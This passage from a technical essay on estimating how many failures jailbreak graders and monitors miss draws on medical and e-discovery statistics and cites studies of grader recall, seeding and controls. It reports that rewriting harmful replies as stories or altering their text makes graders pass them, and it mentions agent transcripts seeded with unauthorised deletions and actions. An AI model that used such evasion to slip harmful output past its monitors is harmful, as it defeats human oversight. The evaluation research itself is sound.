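The correction depends on how the doctors chose whom to biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision and the elusion rate stay unbiased if the choice depended only on the test result, but not if it depended on other information about the patient. If the 40 patients with normal scans had a biopsy because they had lost weight or felt a lump, they probably had cancer more often than the other 360, which would make 57% too low. Red-teamers would make the same mistake if they re-read the passed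 outputs that looked suspicious and treated them as typical, so the sample has to be random.

Checking everyone, but checking negative results less carefully, also tends to make a test look better than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray examination. For the other 74, the investigators took the absence of later signs of a clot as proof that there had been none. A team that carefully reviews every flagged output but skims the passed ones introduces the same bias.

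#### One missed case

Cronin and Vickers wrote their paper to show how badly the correction behaves when missed cases are few. They kept the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans and changed only how many of them found cancer:

| Cancers found in 40 normal scans | Corrected recall |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

One patient out of 500 can move the estimate by 13 points. The zero in the last row is also an ordinary result when misses are rare, and from it the method estimates perfect recall.

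Cronin and Vickers describe a 2004 study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The study found no missed cases and so reported a corrected recall of 100%, but one missed case would have lowered it to 70%. A 2002 study of heart scans had a much more stable estimate because it found 32 missed cases. Its recall was 65%, and it would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

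The study's size is therefore a poor guide to its precision. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which doctors checked 10%, mostly those with high test results. The simulated study measured the test's overall accuracy about as precisely as a study of 100 people in which doctors checked everyone.

#### Two tests and no negatives checked

Using two tests partly avoids the need to check the negatives. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, considers studies in which people take two tests and doctors confirm only the positive results. Suppose two graders read the same outputs, and people confirm 30 of grader A's flags and 24 of grader B's, with 18 failures on both lists. If the graders miss failures independently of each other, A's recall is the share of B's confirmed failures that A also found, 18/24 or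 0.75, and the outputs contain about 40 failures (30/0.75). This is Mills's estimate with the failures B found in place of the planted bugs.

Two language models given similar instructions probably miss many of the same outputs, which would make 0.75 too high. If neither grader has a confirmed flag, there are no lists to compare.

### The elusion test

In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for the ones relevant to the case. Lawyers increasingly use software for the first sort, a practice called technology-assisted review. The software learns from documents that lawyers have marked, people read the documents it ranks as likely to be relevant, and the rest are set aside unread in a discard pile. Before declaring the search complete, the lawyers may read a random sample of the discard pile, which they call an elusion test. The share of relevant documents in the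 sample is an estimate of the elusion rate, the share in the whole pile.

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 documents, the software flags 500 and discards 9,500. The lawyers confirm that 450 of the flagged documents are relevant. They also read 500 of the discarded documents and find 5 relevant ones.

Elusion rate = 5 / 500 = 1%

Missed documents ≈ 1% of 9,500 = 95

Recall ≈ 450 / (450 + 95) = 0.83

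This is Begg and Greenes's correction for the case in which people have checked every positive. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five relevant documents in a sample of 500. The exact 95% interval for that rate is about 0.33% to 2.3%, so the discard pile could contain 31 to 220 relevant documents, and recall could be between 0.67 and 0.94.

The interval is wide because its precision depends mostly on the number of relevant documents in the sample, and a count of 5 could easily have been 3 or 8 by chance. If the lawyers read four times as many discarded documents, 2,000 in all, and found 20 relevant ones, the estimate would still be 0.83, but the interval would narrow by about half, to between 0.75 and 0.89.

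The lawyers could also sample from the whole collection, find the relevant documents in the sample, and count how many of them the software had flagged. That measures recall directly, but they would need about 400 relevant documents to estimate it to within five percentage points. In this collection, 5.45% of the documents are relevant, so they would have to read more than 7,000 of the 10,000. If one red-team output in 1,000 is a failure, reviewers would have to read about 400,000 outputs to find 400 failures this way.

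#### What can an elusion test certify?

Lawyers disagree about how useful the test is. *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, discusses a collection with few relevant documents. Reviewers read 1,078 documents from a discard pile of about 100,000 and find 3 relevant ones. The pile probably contains between 60 and 810 relevant documents, which puts recall between 83% and 99%. The article describes that range as more than adequate, even though it is wider than the usual target.

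It might be adequate for that collection, where the review had found roughly 4,000 relevant documents. But a pass mark based on the elusion rate alone can allow low recall when the review has found few relevant documents. By the article's calculation, a sample of 1,078 with no more than 7 relevant documents shows with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is below 1.33%. In a pile of 100,000, that allows up to 1,330 missed documents. Recall is then at least 0.75 if the review found 4,000 relevant documents, but the guarantee falls to 0.23 if it found only 400.

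ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* raises a different objection. Recall calculated from an elusion test combines human decisions made during the review with those made later on the sample, and the two sets may not match. The article lists several reasons, including changes in the reviewers' instructions, turnover among the reviewers, and the bias of people who know that every document in the sample has already been judged irrelevant. Careless checking makes the search look better, because the estimated recall rises from 0.83 to 0.89 if these readers notice only 3 of the 5 relevant documents in the sample of 500.

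In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue that recall estimates are meaningful only if the people judging the validation sample do so independently of the review. The remedy is to mix documents from the flagged and discarded piles, a form of stratified sampling, and have people judge them without knowing which pile each came from. An article in Ediscovery Bulletin (2016) argues against testing for elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. It lists elusion among the "complex vocabulary and rituals" that have put lawyers off the technology, and argues that it has no place in the best-performing method, continuous active learning, in which the software keeps learning from the reviewers' decisions.

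The objection about mismatched decisions seems arithmetically correct to me, and a slightly different form of it applies to red teaming.

After a clean result, the calculation uses no confirmed flags from the original grading, so only the decisions on the sample matter. The remaining bias comes from readers who know that the grader passed every output they are reviewing and therefore expect to find nothing.

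### Re-review after a clean result

An elusion test can estimate recall only if the review has found something. Suppose a campaign of 3,000 attempts ends with no confirmed flags, and people re-read 500 of the outputs the grader passed. The numerator of recall is the number of confirmed flags, which is zero.

If the readers find no failures, the estimated recall is 0 / (0 + 0), which is undefined. If they find 2 failures, the elusion rate is 0.4%, the campaign contains about 12 failures, and the estimated recall is 0/12, or zero. That zero is only an estimate, because a grader with a recall of 0.2 would miss all 12 failures about 7% of the time.

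The formula works again with one confirmed flag. If the sample of 500 contains no failures, the estimated recall is then 100%. But the campaign could still contain about 18 missed failures, so recall could be as low as 1/19, or about 5%.

The same 500 readings do put an upper limit on the failure rate, because calculating that limit doesn't require knowing the grader's recall. The limit is 0.6% if the readers find no failures and about 1.3% if they find 2.

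The bound from re-review applies only to one campaign, so a team that relies on it has to read another 500 outputs every time. An estimate of the grader's recall can be reused if the failures in the next campaign are of a similar kind. Evaluators could get one by running the same attacks on a weaker model that fails often, then doing an elusion test on the outputs. If that gave the lawyers' figures, a recall of 0.83 with an interval from 0.67 to 0.94, the upper bound for a clean campaign of 3,000 attempts on the stronger model would be 0.12% at the estimate and 0.15% at the low end of the interval. Both are far below the 0.6% from re-review, but they hold only if the grader catches the stronger model's failures as often as it catches the weaker model's. The stronger model's failures may well be subtler, and a clean campaign gives evaluators no examples to check.

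## How much language-model graders miss: measurements from 2023 to 2026

Jailbreak researchers usually measure a grader's recall on a test set of model outputs that people have already labelled as failures or harmless. Published figures range from zero to almost 1, and the same grader can do well on one test set and much worse on another.

### From refusal phrases to language models

In 2023, graders often just checked whether a reply began with a stock refusal phrase, and counted the attack as a success if it did not. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this method easy to run and reproducible but a weak proxy for success, because a reply can avoid refusing and still be useless to an attacker.

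Two benchmarks from 2024 offered better graders. HarmBench included a classifier, fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, that decides whether a reply shows a given harmful behaviour. StrongREJECT included a written rubric for a general language model to apply. A refusal scores zero, and any other reply gets a score for how specific and convincing it is.

Researchers accepted graders like these because their labels agreed with people's. *HarmBench* checked its classifier on about 600 human-labelled outputs, according to *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025). For *JailbreakBench* (2024), three experts labelled 200 replies to jailbreak prompts and agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The paper compared six graders with the experts' labels and chose a prompted Llama 3 70B, which was about as good as GPT-4 and raised few false alarms. It acknowledges that a grader this cautious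 may systematically lower the measured success of every attack.

Preferring misses to false alarms is sensible when comparing attacks, since a false alarm credits an attack with a success it never had. For a clean result, misses are worse, because people can check false alarms and throw them out, but misses go unnoticed.

Phrase lists are also still in use. *When Scanners Lie* examined Garak, a popular open-source tool that automatically runs large numbers of attacks, and found that 82% of its built-in graders follow fixed rules such as matching text. A language-model grader run on the same replies disagreed with Garak's graders on more than 5% of verdicts in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of verdicts in six of those categories.

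### Agreement and recall on the same 596 outputs

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models, each prompted with a short question about whether the reply complied with the harmful request. The test used 596 outputs from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labelled each output, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. The published rates imply 270 failures and 326 harmless outputs.

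The last column of this table, calculated from those counts, gives the agreement each grader would have if only 1% of the outputs were failures.

| Grader | Failures flagged, of 270 | Harmless outputs flagged, of 326 | Recall | Agreement with people | Agreement at 1% failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 0.974 | 90.1% | 84.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 0.648 | 77.2% | 87.2% |
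| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 0.174 | 62.1% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 0.059 | 57.1% | 98.5% |

If θ is the share of outputs that are failures, r the recall and c the specificity, then

agreement = θ · r + (1 − θ) · c

When θ is 45%, as it is here, recall has nearly half the weight in agreement. When θ is 1%, recall has almost no weight and the order of the graders reverses, so the grader that misses 94% of failures has the highest agreement of the four and the one that misses 3% has the lowest. A grader that never flagged anything would have 99% agreement, higher than all four. The calculation assumes that recall and specificity stay the same as failures become rarer, which may not hold for real outputs, but the reversal comes from the weights in the formula.

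For a campaign of 3,000 attempts with no confirmed failures, the four recall figures give upper bounds on the true failure rate of 0.10%, 0.15%, 0.57% and 1.7%. The classifier's tighter bound requires more human work. At the rate it flags harmless outputs in this set, people would check and reject about 480 false alarms, compared with about 18 for Qwen2.5-3B.

Gao recommends multiplying the reported attack success rate by the grader's precision, and acknowledges that this doesn't correct for low recall. Qwen2.5-3B flags 3.0% of these outputs, and the correction lowers that to 2.7%, but the true rate is 45%. Dividing by recall as well, as the Rogan–Gladen estimator does once false alarms are removed, gives 45%.

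Gao's three low figures don't establish how much language models miss in general. Gao didn't tune the prompts, tested no frontier model, and cut each reply to its first 512 tokens (word fragments), so a grader would miss any harm that came later. The classifier also had an advantage because HarmBench's makers had built the test set to validate it.

Average error hides low recall in the same way. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) compares its own grading method with a plainly prompted model on human labels from StrongREJECT, where 21% of the replies are jailbreaks. The two differed little in average error, so the paper also reports F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. The new method scored 0.61 to 0.69, and the plain prompt scored 0.07 to 0.58, depending on the model used. With 21% jailbreaks, an F1 of 0.07 means the grader caught fewer than one in five of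 them.

### Better prompts and different outputs

Mu's comparison tests six graders from the research literature. The five that need a general language model all used the same 27-billion-parameter model, which separates the effect of the grading procedure from that of the model. One of the two test sets contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack. It excludes refusals, which makes the remaining cases harder to judge. People labelled 73 of the 330 replies as successful jailbreaks.

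The best grader was JADES, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores how well the reply answers each. Its published scores imply that it flagged 67 of the 73 failures that people identified, a recall of 0.92. StrongREJECT's rubric flagged 65 (0.89), and JailbreakBench's prompt, which asks for one overall verdict, flagged 55 (0.75). JailbreakBench's grader agreed with people on 85.5% of the replies, but a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed on 78%.

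The same model can have a recall of 0.75 or 0.92 depending on how the grader poses the question. Mu warns that each test set came from a paper that also proposed one of the six graders, so a set and its grader may share assumptions about what a jailbreak is. However, JADES came first on both sets, including the one from another paper.

The HarmBench classifier, which is a fixed model with a fixed prompt, appears in several of these studies, so its recall can be compared across outputs:

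| Outputs | Failures in the set | Recall of the HarmBench classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench's own validation set (Gao) | 270 | 0.97 |
| Replies collected for JailbreakBench (Eiras and colleagues) | 50 | 0.88 |
| Replies of four models to five attacks (Mu) | about 210 | about 0.86 |
| The JailbreakBench replies, rewritten as news | 50 | 0.76 |
| The JailbreakBench replies, rewritten as stories | 50 | 0.64 |

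The third figure is reconstructed from Mu's printed scores, and Mu also counts partial successes as failures, which may lower the figure. The last two rows come from an experiment on style, in which Eiras and colleagues took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. People who labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the old labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had not removed the harm for human readers.

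The graders had the most trouble with stories. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 0.12 on the original replies to 0.36 on stories, or 12 more misses out of 50. Google's ShieldGemma went from 0.50 to 0.70. WildGuard, the best of the four on the original replies, went from 0.02 to 0.12 according to the paper's table, although the paper's text gives the rise as 0.12. Meta's Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on stories than on the originals, and bulleted lists made little difference to any of the graders. One output is worth two percentage points, so the small changes aren't meaningful, but 12 extra misses are unlikely to be chance. Red-teamers will probably meet this problem because many jailbreaks ask the target model for fiction.

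Someone who sets out to fool a grader can alter a text so that the grader passes it while the harm stays intact. Eiras and colleagues found alterations that made WildGuard pass all 50 of the harmful replies. In Gao's tests, the three prompted models reversed between 57% and 100% of their correct flags on altered replies. The HarmBench classifier reversed only 3.4%, but a more elaborate attack reversed 21 of the 30 flags it targeted. Two people checked 80 of the altered replies and, after settling their few disagreements, judged all 80 still harmful.

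### A miss rate that doesn't fit its own benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published by an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, describes a grader made up of several language models. The grader first looks for a refusal, then decodes any disguised text, then scores how far the reply legitimises the harmful act and how far it helps someone carry it out. Measured against human labels, it judged 16.4% of hazardous replies safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its designers had tuned it to keep the first figure low, because missing a hazard is the more dangerous error.

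With a recall of 0.836, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean attempts would rise only to 0.12%. But there are reasons to distrust that recall figure, including the benchmark's own results. According to the published error rates, the grader flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of hazardous ones, so it should flag at least 37.9% of any mix of the two. Across the benchmark, it flagged only 18.65% of the replies to jailbreak prompts and 11.08% of the replies to plain ones. With the published rates and the 18.65%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an impossible true rate of −42%.

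The false-alarm rate on the benchmark's replies must therefore be less than half the rate on the labelled ones, perhaps because the labelled set held more borderline cases and fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge safe. Since the false-alarm rate did not carry over from the labelled replies to the benchmark in the same paper, the miss rate may not have either, and nothing suggests that it did.

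The labelled data is fairly limited. It covers 859 responses from 12 AI systems, produced using 15 harmful requests and ten attacks. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict (reliability score 0.88), but the rest had one reviewer each. Maple and colleagues used the same labels to choose among candidate graders, which tends to make the chosen grader's error rates look lower than they are. They also found that the labels varied more with the AI system that wrote the response than with the person judging it, and they plan to collect responses from more systems.

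Three of the eight systems in the benchmark appeared safer under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet say why. The systems may have recognised the attacks or failed to follow the altered requests, or the grader may have failed to understand some disguised harmful replies.

### Graders that never use one of their labels

Graders that sort replies into more than two classes can miss one class entirely. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, combined 100 harmful requests with nine known types of attack and collected a target model's replies, repeating this to get four sets of 900. Each grader labelled every reply as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The reference label was the majority vote of three calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

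When the small model Llama 3.1 8B graded replies from Gemma 3 12B, it agreed with the reference on 78.0% of labels. However, it labeled no replies as compliance, while the reference labeled 128. The agreement came from refusals, which made up 71.6% of the reference's labels, so a grader that always answered "refusal" would have scored almost as well. Like the automatic gate on the food-ordering agent, this grader would have reported a failure rate of zero whatever the target model did.

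The grader labeled 96 of the 128 compliant replies as evasion and 32 as refusal. Three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters made the same kind of error, correctly labeling between 0 and 42 of the 128. Bin Safi attributes this to the rubric, which describes evasion partly as drifting into fiction or an educational overview. Many attacks ask for those forms, and a small model that answers in one word may respond to a reply's form instead of its content. Bin Safi hasn't tested this explanation by changing the rubric. Larger graders mostly avoided the problem, with Claude Opus 5 correctly labeling 117 of the 128 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 121. Size alone doesn't determine accuracy, though, because gpt-oss-20b did about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

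All these recall figures are measured against a reference grader that also misses failures. Four volunteers read 188 replies from two of the sets. Their labels, weighted to represent a whole set, put compliance at 28.2% for Gemma's replies, compared with 14.9% from the reference on the same sample. The human sample is small and the 95% interval is wide (18.8% to 40.8%), but even its low end is above the reference's figure. A grader that matched the reference perfectly could still miss a large share of what people call failures.

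Bin Safi proposes checking graders without human labels by comparing how many replies each one put in each class. If one grader finds compliance in at least 10% of replies and another finds at most a third as much, the second is suspect. On the set with the fewest compliant replies, no grader reached 10%, so the rule gave no warning, although Llama 3.1 8B identified only 2 of the 41 compliant replies. The rule would also give no warning after any campaign that produced very few failures. The counts can still help people choose which replies to review. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 180 of Gemma's replies as evasions, and reading just those would have turned up 96 of the 128 compliant replies it had missed.

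### An audit that read only flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest human audit of jailbreak graders discussed here, and it concludes that they do little better than chance. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and ran StrongREJECT's trained grader over the replies. People then read only the replies it flagged and rated each from 1 to 5 for harm, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers left out the rest to limit costs, because one attack makes up to 10,000 tries per request and nearly all the replies are harmless.

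The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The lower figure is probably a slip, since the researchers labelled 2,370 replies and hired labellers for 4,272, which adds up to 6,642. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. Those counts add up to 6,642 too, but the percentages are swapped. If the counts are right, about four in five of StrongREJECT's flags on these outputs were false alarms.

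The audit can't measure StrongREJECT's recall, because nobody read the replies that the grader judged safe. This is the most extreme form of the verification bias in the medical studies, with no negative results checked. The paper's corrected success rates are the raw rates multiplied by precision, with no adjustment for misses, so they can't be higher than the raw rates.

The same selection affects the results for the four other graders in the audit. The researchers drew a balanced sample of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, and found that accuracy was often near 50%. On replies to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the sample, so the sample contains none of the easy refusals that graders normally classify correctly. StrongREJECT had also detected every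 harmful reply, and these may be easier than average for other graders to detect. The sample therefore probably exaggerates how often these graders raise false alarms, and recall measured on it would probably be too high.

Estimating recall from two graders' lists assumes that the graders miss failures independently. However, the four graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a type of request and were wrong. On replies that three of them had all misjudged, the fourth's accuracy fell as low as 17%. Mistaken human labels may explain some of this, since one wrong label can make every grader look wrong. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the researchers checked 90 of the labels and found 95% agreement. If graders do miss the same failures, a second grader catches fewer additional ones than independence would predict.

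### Attack, target model and topic

Bin Safi's labels make it possible to hold the grader and its rubric fixed and vary only the attack and the target model. These are the numbers of reference-compliant replies that two graders also labelled as compliance:

| Type of attack | Llama 3.3 70B, replies from Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B, replies from Gemma 3 12B | gpt-oss-20b, replies from Qwen2.5 7B | gpt-oss-20b, replies from Gemma 3 12B |
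| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request in the past tense | 40 of 45 | 33 of 63 | 45 of 45 | 62 of 63 |
| Assigned persona | 14 of 29 | 6 of 16 | 29 of 29 | 14 of 16 |
| Fictional framing | 2 of 26 | 0 of 15 | 26 of 26 | 11 of 15 |
| All types | 92 of 152 | 60 of 128 | 151 of 152 | 119 of 128 |

Llama 3.3 70B caught 89% of Qwen's compliant replies to past-tense requests but 52% of Gemma's. It caught 8% of Qwen's compliant replies to fiction requests. Even gpt-oss-20b, which missed 1 of Qwen's 152 compliant replies, missed 4 of Gemma's 15 compliant replies to fiction requests.

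The evidence on whether miss rates vary by topic is weaker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that accuracy differed between categories of harm and between individual requests. Average accuracy was 70% on the 41 easiest requests and 57% on all requests (a caption gives 53%). These figures measure accuracy, not recall, and cover only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. Maple and colleagues publish a single miss rate for eleven kinds of hazard and warn that the rate may differ between them.

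A grader's overall recall is an average over the attacks, targets and topics in the test set, weighted by how many failures each contributed. For Llama 3.3 70B on replies from Qwen, overall recall is 0.61, which would put the bound from 3,000 clean attempts at 0.16%. The bound would be 0.11% if every attempt were a past-tense request and 1.3% if every attempt used fiction. A red team with a clean campaign doesn't know which types of attack produced the failures its grader missed, so it can't choose the right weights. It would need recall figures for its own grader and prompt, on replies from its own target model, for each type of attack it used.

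## Seeding confirmed failures into language-model grading, 2025 to 2026

Seeding gives a red team a useful estimate of its grader's recall only if the seeds resemble the failures the campaign might produce and reach the grader the same way real outputs do.

### The procedure

1. Collect outputs that look like failures.
2. Have people confirm each one under the campaign's written criteria, and discard the ones they reject.
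3. Remove anything that would mark an output as a seed, such as an unusual file name, date or layout, and keep a separate list of which outputs are seeds.
4. Send the seeds through the same software as the campaign's outputs, along with some harmless outputs prepared in the same way.
5. Record the final verdict on each seed and the reason the grader gave.
6. Use the list to remove the seeds before counting the campaign's failures.

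People have to confirm the seeds because an output that got past a model's refusals may still be harmless. One red-teamer interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem". Others had trouble with replies that mixed harmful and harmless content. If harmless outputs become seeds, a grader that correctly passes them will appear to have missed failures.

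If people check the grader's flags, they should also check the flagged seeds, so that the measured recall accounts for true failures that they reject. A grader can flag a faulty item for the wrong reason, as *From Prose to Properties* (2026) notes in a study of faults planted in research evidence. A checker who looked only at that reason might reject the flag and miss the failure.

Seeds left in the records can inflate the measured failure rate. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that checks the daily output of an AI agent system for invented content. The program's own test suite added made-up failure records to the live history about three times a day for roughly two months. Wu found them only when deciding whether to let the program trigger alerts. If 80 flagged seeds were added to the records of 3,000 attempts with no flagged failures and never removed, the apparent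 failure rate would be 2.6%.

### Where the seeds come from

The easiest seeds to get are confirmed flags from earlier campaigns, but they inflate the recall estimate because the grader has already caught them. A grader that always gives the same verdict on the same text will flag them all again, so the measured recall will be 1 whatever the true recall is.

The bias is smaller when the grader's verdicts vary between runs, but it doesn't go away. Let p be the probability that the grader flags a particular failure. The true recall r is the average of p over all failures. A failure becomes a seed only if the grader flagged it, so failures with a high p are over-represented among the seeds, and the expected result is

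measured recall = average(p²) / average(p) = r + variance(p) / r

If failures split evenly into two groups, and the grader flags 90% of one group and 10% of the other, its true recall is 0.5, but its recall on seeds taken from its own flags would be 0.82. If it flagged none of 3,000 attempts, using 0.82 would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.12% instead of 0.20%.

Seeds flagged by a different grader are less biased only if the two graders tend to miss different failures. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 language models as graders of AI coding sessions. Scoring errors were strongly correlated among Anthropic's Claude models (up to 0.78) and between two OpenAI models (0.76), but Google's Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. If the grader is a Claude or GPT model, a second one from the same developer would probably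 flag many of the same failures.

Wu's program shows how much recall can differ between old failures and new ones. It has five fixed rules, each based on specific past incidents, and a language model that reads an output only when one of the rules has fired. The rules caught all six test cases taken from past incidents, but none of four cases for which nobody had written a rule. A test on only the six old cases would therefore have given a recall of 1. Because there were only four new cases, catching none of them is still compatible with a true recall of up to about 53% on new failures.

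Failures that people found without the grader's help avoid this bias. They can come from users' complaints, attackers who read their own transcripts, or people reading a random sample of outputs. In an earlier study of the same agent system, Wu found that people reading its output as ordinary users had discovered about 70% of the failures that raised no alarm. The sample must include outputs that the grader flagged as well as those it passed. If every seed came from the passed outputs, the grader would already have missed all of them once, and its estimated recall would be far too low.

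These failures can be too rare to provide enough seeds. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) set a minimum of 10 examples in advance for a study of AI agents that invent facts, but the planned 55 runs produced two. A target model good enough to produce a clean campaign will supply even fewer.

Red-teamers can get many failures by running the same attacks on a model with weaker safeguards. These failures may be easier to grade, however, because a model that seldom refuses can answer in full, while a better-guarded model may give only part of an answer or surround it with warnings. Recall can also differ between target models for the same type of attack, as it did in Bin Safi's tests.

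Evaluators can also write the failures themselves, which lets them choose the type, severity and position of each one.

### Failures written into real transcripts

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took real coding sessions from its own work and a public collection. A language model edited a failure into each session, such as an exposed password or a deletion that the user hadn't authorised. A filter then removed sessions that no longer looked plausible, for example because they showed the result of a command that nobody had run. This left 2,904 transcripts covering five kinds of failure. Each grader was told which kind to look for, but not what the editing model had inserted or where.

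The graders scored severity from 1 to 10, and Apollo Research reported how well the scores matched a reference instead of reporting recall. Computing recall requires choosing a threshold for a flag, and the result depends heavily on that choice. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 scored it 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored it 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored it 7. With a threshold of 7, only three of the seven would have flagged it. Opus 4.8 ranked transcripts by severity better than any other single model, so a grader can put outputs in nearly the right order and still miss many failures at a fixed threshold.

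Apollo Research's main caveat is that language models also produced the reference scores, so a grader does well by agreeing with other models. The reference scores matched the researchers' own judgement in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. They also warn that the mix of inserted failures reflects their own choices. Only 45 of the 2,904 transcripts had the highest severity, because catastrophes are hard to insert plausibly. Grading a red-team campaign may also be harder, since the criteria usually cover many kinds of harm and nobody tells the grader which to look for.

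Dubey tested small statistical monitors on both inserted and natural failures. The monitors raise an alarm when an agent's behaviour departs from that of healthy runs. Among inserted failures, the main monitor caught 48% to 100% of agents stuck in loops, depending on the dataset. Among natural failures, the monitors caught one of three fabrications, and they tended to rank natural failures as less suspicious than healthy runs. The study shows that a monitor that catches inserted failures can still miss natural ones. However, the natural set was small and the monitors weren't language models, so the study doesn't show that language-model graders have the same problem.

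Dubey measured a language-model grader on 161 labelled prompts and found that it detected 55% of failures, whereas an earlier analysis had assumed 90%. The grader caught every case in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent had received corrupted content. Seeding only goal-drift failures would therefore have given an estimated recall of 100%.

The choice of which seeds to keep can bias the estimate in either direction. A plausibility filter that removes clumsy edits makes the seeds harder to spot, as it should. Dropping every case that people disagree about makes them easier to spot, because only the obvious ones remain.

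### Harmless controls

Editing a transcript may leave traces, and a grader might react to those instead of the harm. Evaluators can check for this by making harmless edits in the same way and seeing whether the grader flags the edited transcripts.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, built such a comparison for AI agents that work with patients' electronic health records. The study began with 193 transcripts that had passed two automatic checks, and made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error, such as a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory test. It also made 60 copies with harmless edits, such as an extra zero at the end of a decimal number. Six open-weight language models then graded everything. For each type of error, Ghafouri calculated

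difference = (flag rate on faulty copies) − (flag rate on the correct originals)

A grader that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a difference of zero. The table shows the results when Ghafouri gave the graders more of the transcript and told them to examine each step. The last two columns give the difference in percentage points.

| What the graders saw | Correct originals flagged | Difference, errors that left the final answer unchanged | Difference, errors that changed the final answer |
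| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task and final answer | 54% | −1 | 0 |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 39% | 46 | 16 |
| The same, plus responses from the records system | 7% | 81 | 68 |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 6% | 81 | 59 |

When the graders saw only the final answer, they flagged faulty and correct transcripts about equally often. Someone who looked only at the faulty transcripts might have reported a recall of about one half. No prompt or better model could fix this, because a grader that sees only the final answer cannot detect errors that leave it unchanged. The benchmark's own rule-based grader accepted all 38 transcripts with a missing laboratory test.

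A high false-alarm rate doesn't invalidate a recall figure if people carefully read every flagged output. A grader that flags 54% of outputs at random passes 54% of the failures on to them, but in a real campaign it would also send them 54% of the harmless outputs. If a grader flags half of the harmless controls but only 1% of the campaign's outputs, it is probably responding to the way evaluators prepared the seeds and controls, and its recall on the seeds doesn't apply to the campaign.

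*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a more extreme case. A language model flagged 97% of a set of agent runs as failures, including all 64 successful ones. The probability the model gave to "failure", used instead of its written score, was slightly higher for successful runs than for failed ones (0.955 against 0.937). Success in these tasks depended on the final state of a database, which the transcript didn't show.

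### Testing whether a grader can report a failure at all

A positive control is a test on a case where the right answer is known to be yes. It is most useful after a campaign that recorded no successes, because the grader may be unable to report one.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a defence that diverts AI attackers from a web application to an isolated copy of it. An automatic grader monitored the real application and reported no successful attacks by one of the attackers in any defended run. To test the grader, the researchers then set up fresh copies of 20 applications with no attacker present. In all 20, the grader rejected an empty answer and a secret taken from the isolated copy, and accepted the real application's secret. For three of the vulnerabilities, they also checked that the grader detected a forbidden outgoing request. All 166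 checks gave the expected result.

This rules out a grader that can't report success, which would make an upper bound infinite. It is weaker evidence about recall, because submitting the correct secret is about the simplest success for the grader to detect. The control didn't test other ways the attackers could have succeeded, including gaining administrator access.

*AfterVibe* (2026) used known failures to compare two graders of computer code. The researchers took 72 tasks for which both graders had accepted the correct code, and replaced that code with versions that were certain to be wrong. The first grader, which checked conditions written for each task, accepted none of the versions that lacked the new code entirely and 1.4% of those with code from a different task. The second, which ran test commands, accepted 58% and 51%, respectively. Many of its commands had existed before the task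 and only checked, for instance, that the program could be built. The second grader could report a failure, so it would have passed a simple positive control, but its recall on the versions without the new code was only 0.42.

### Grading one output at a time

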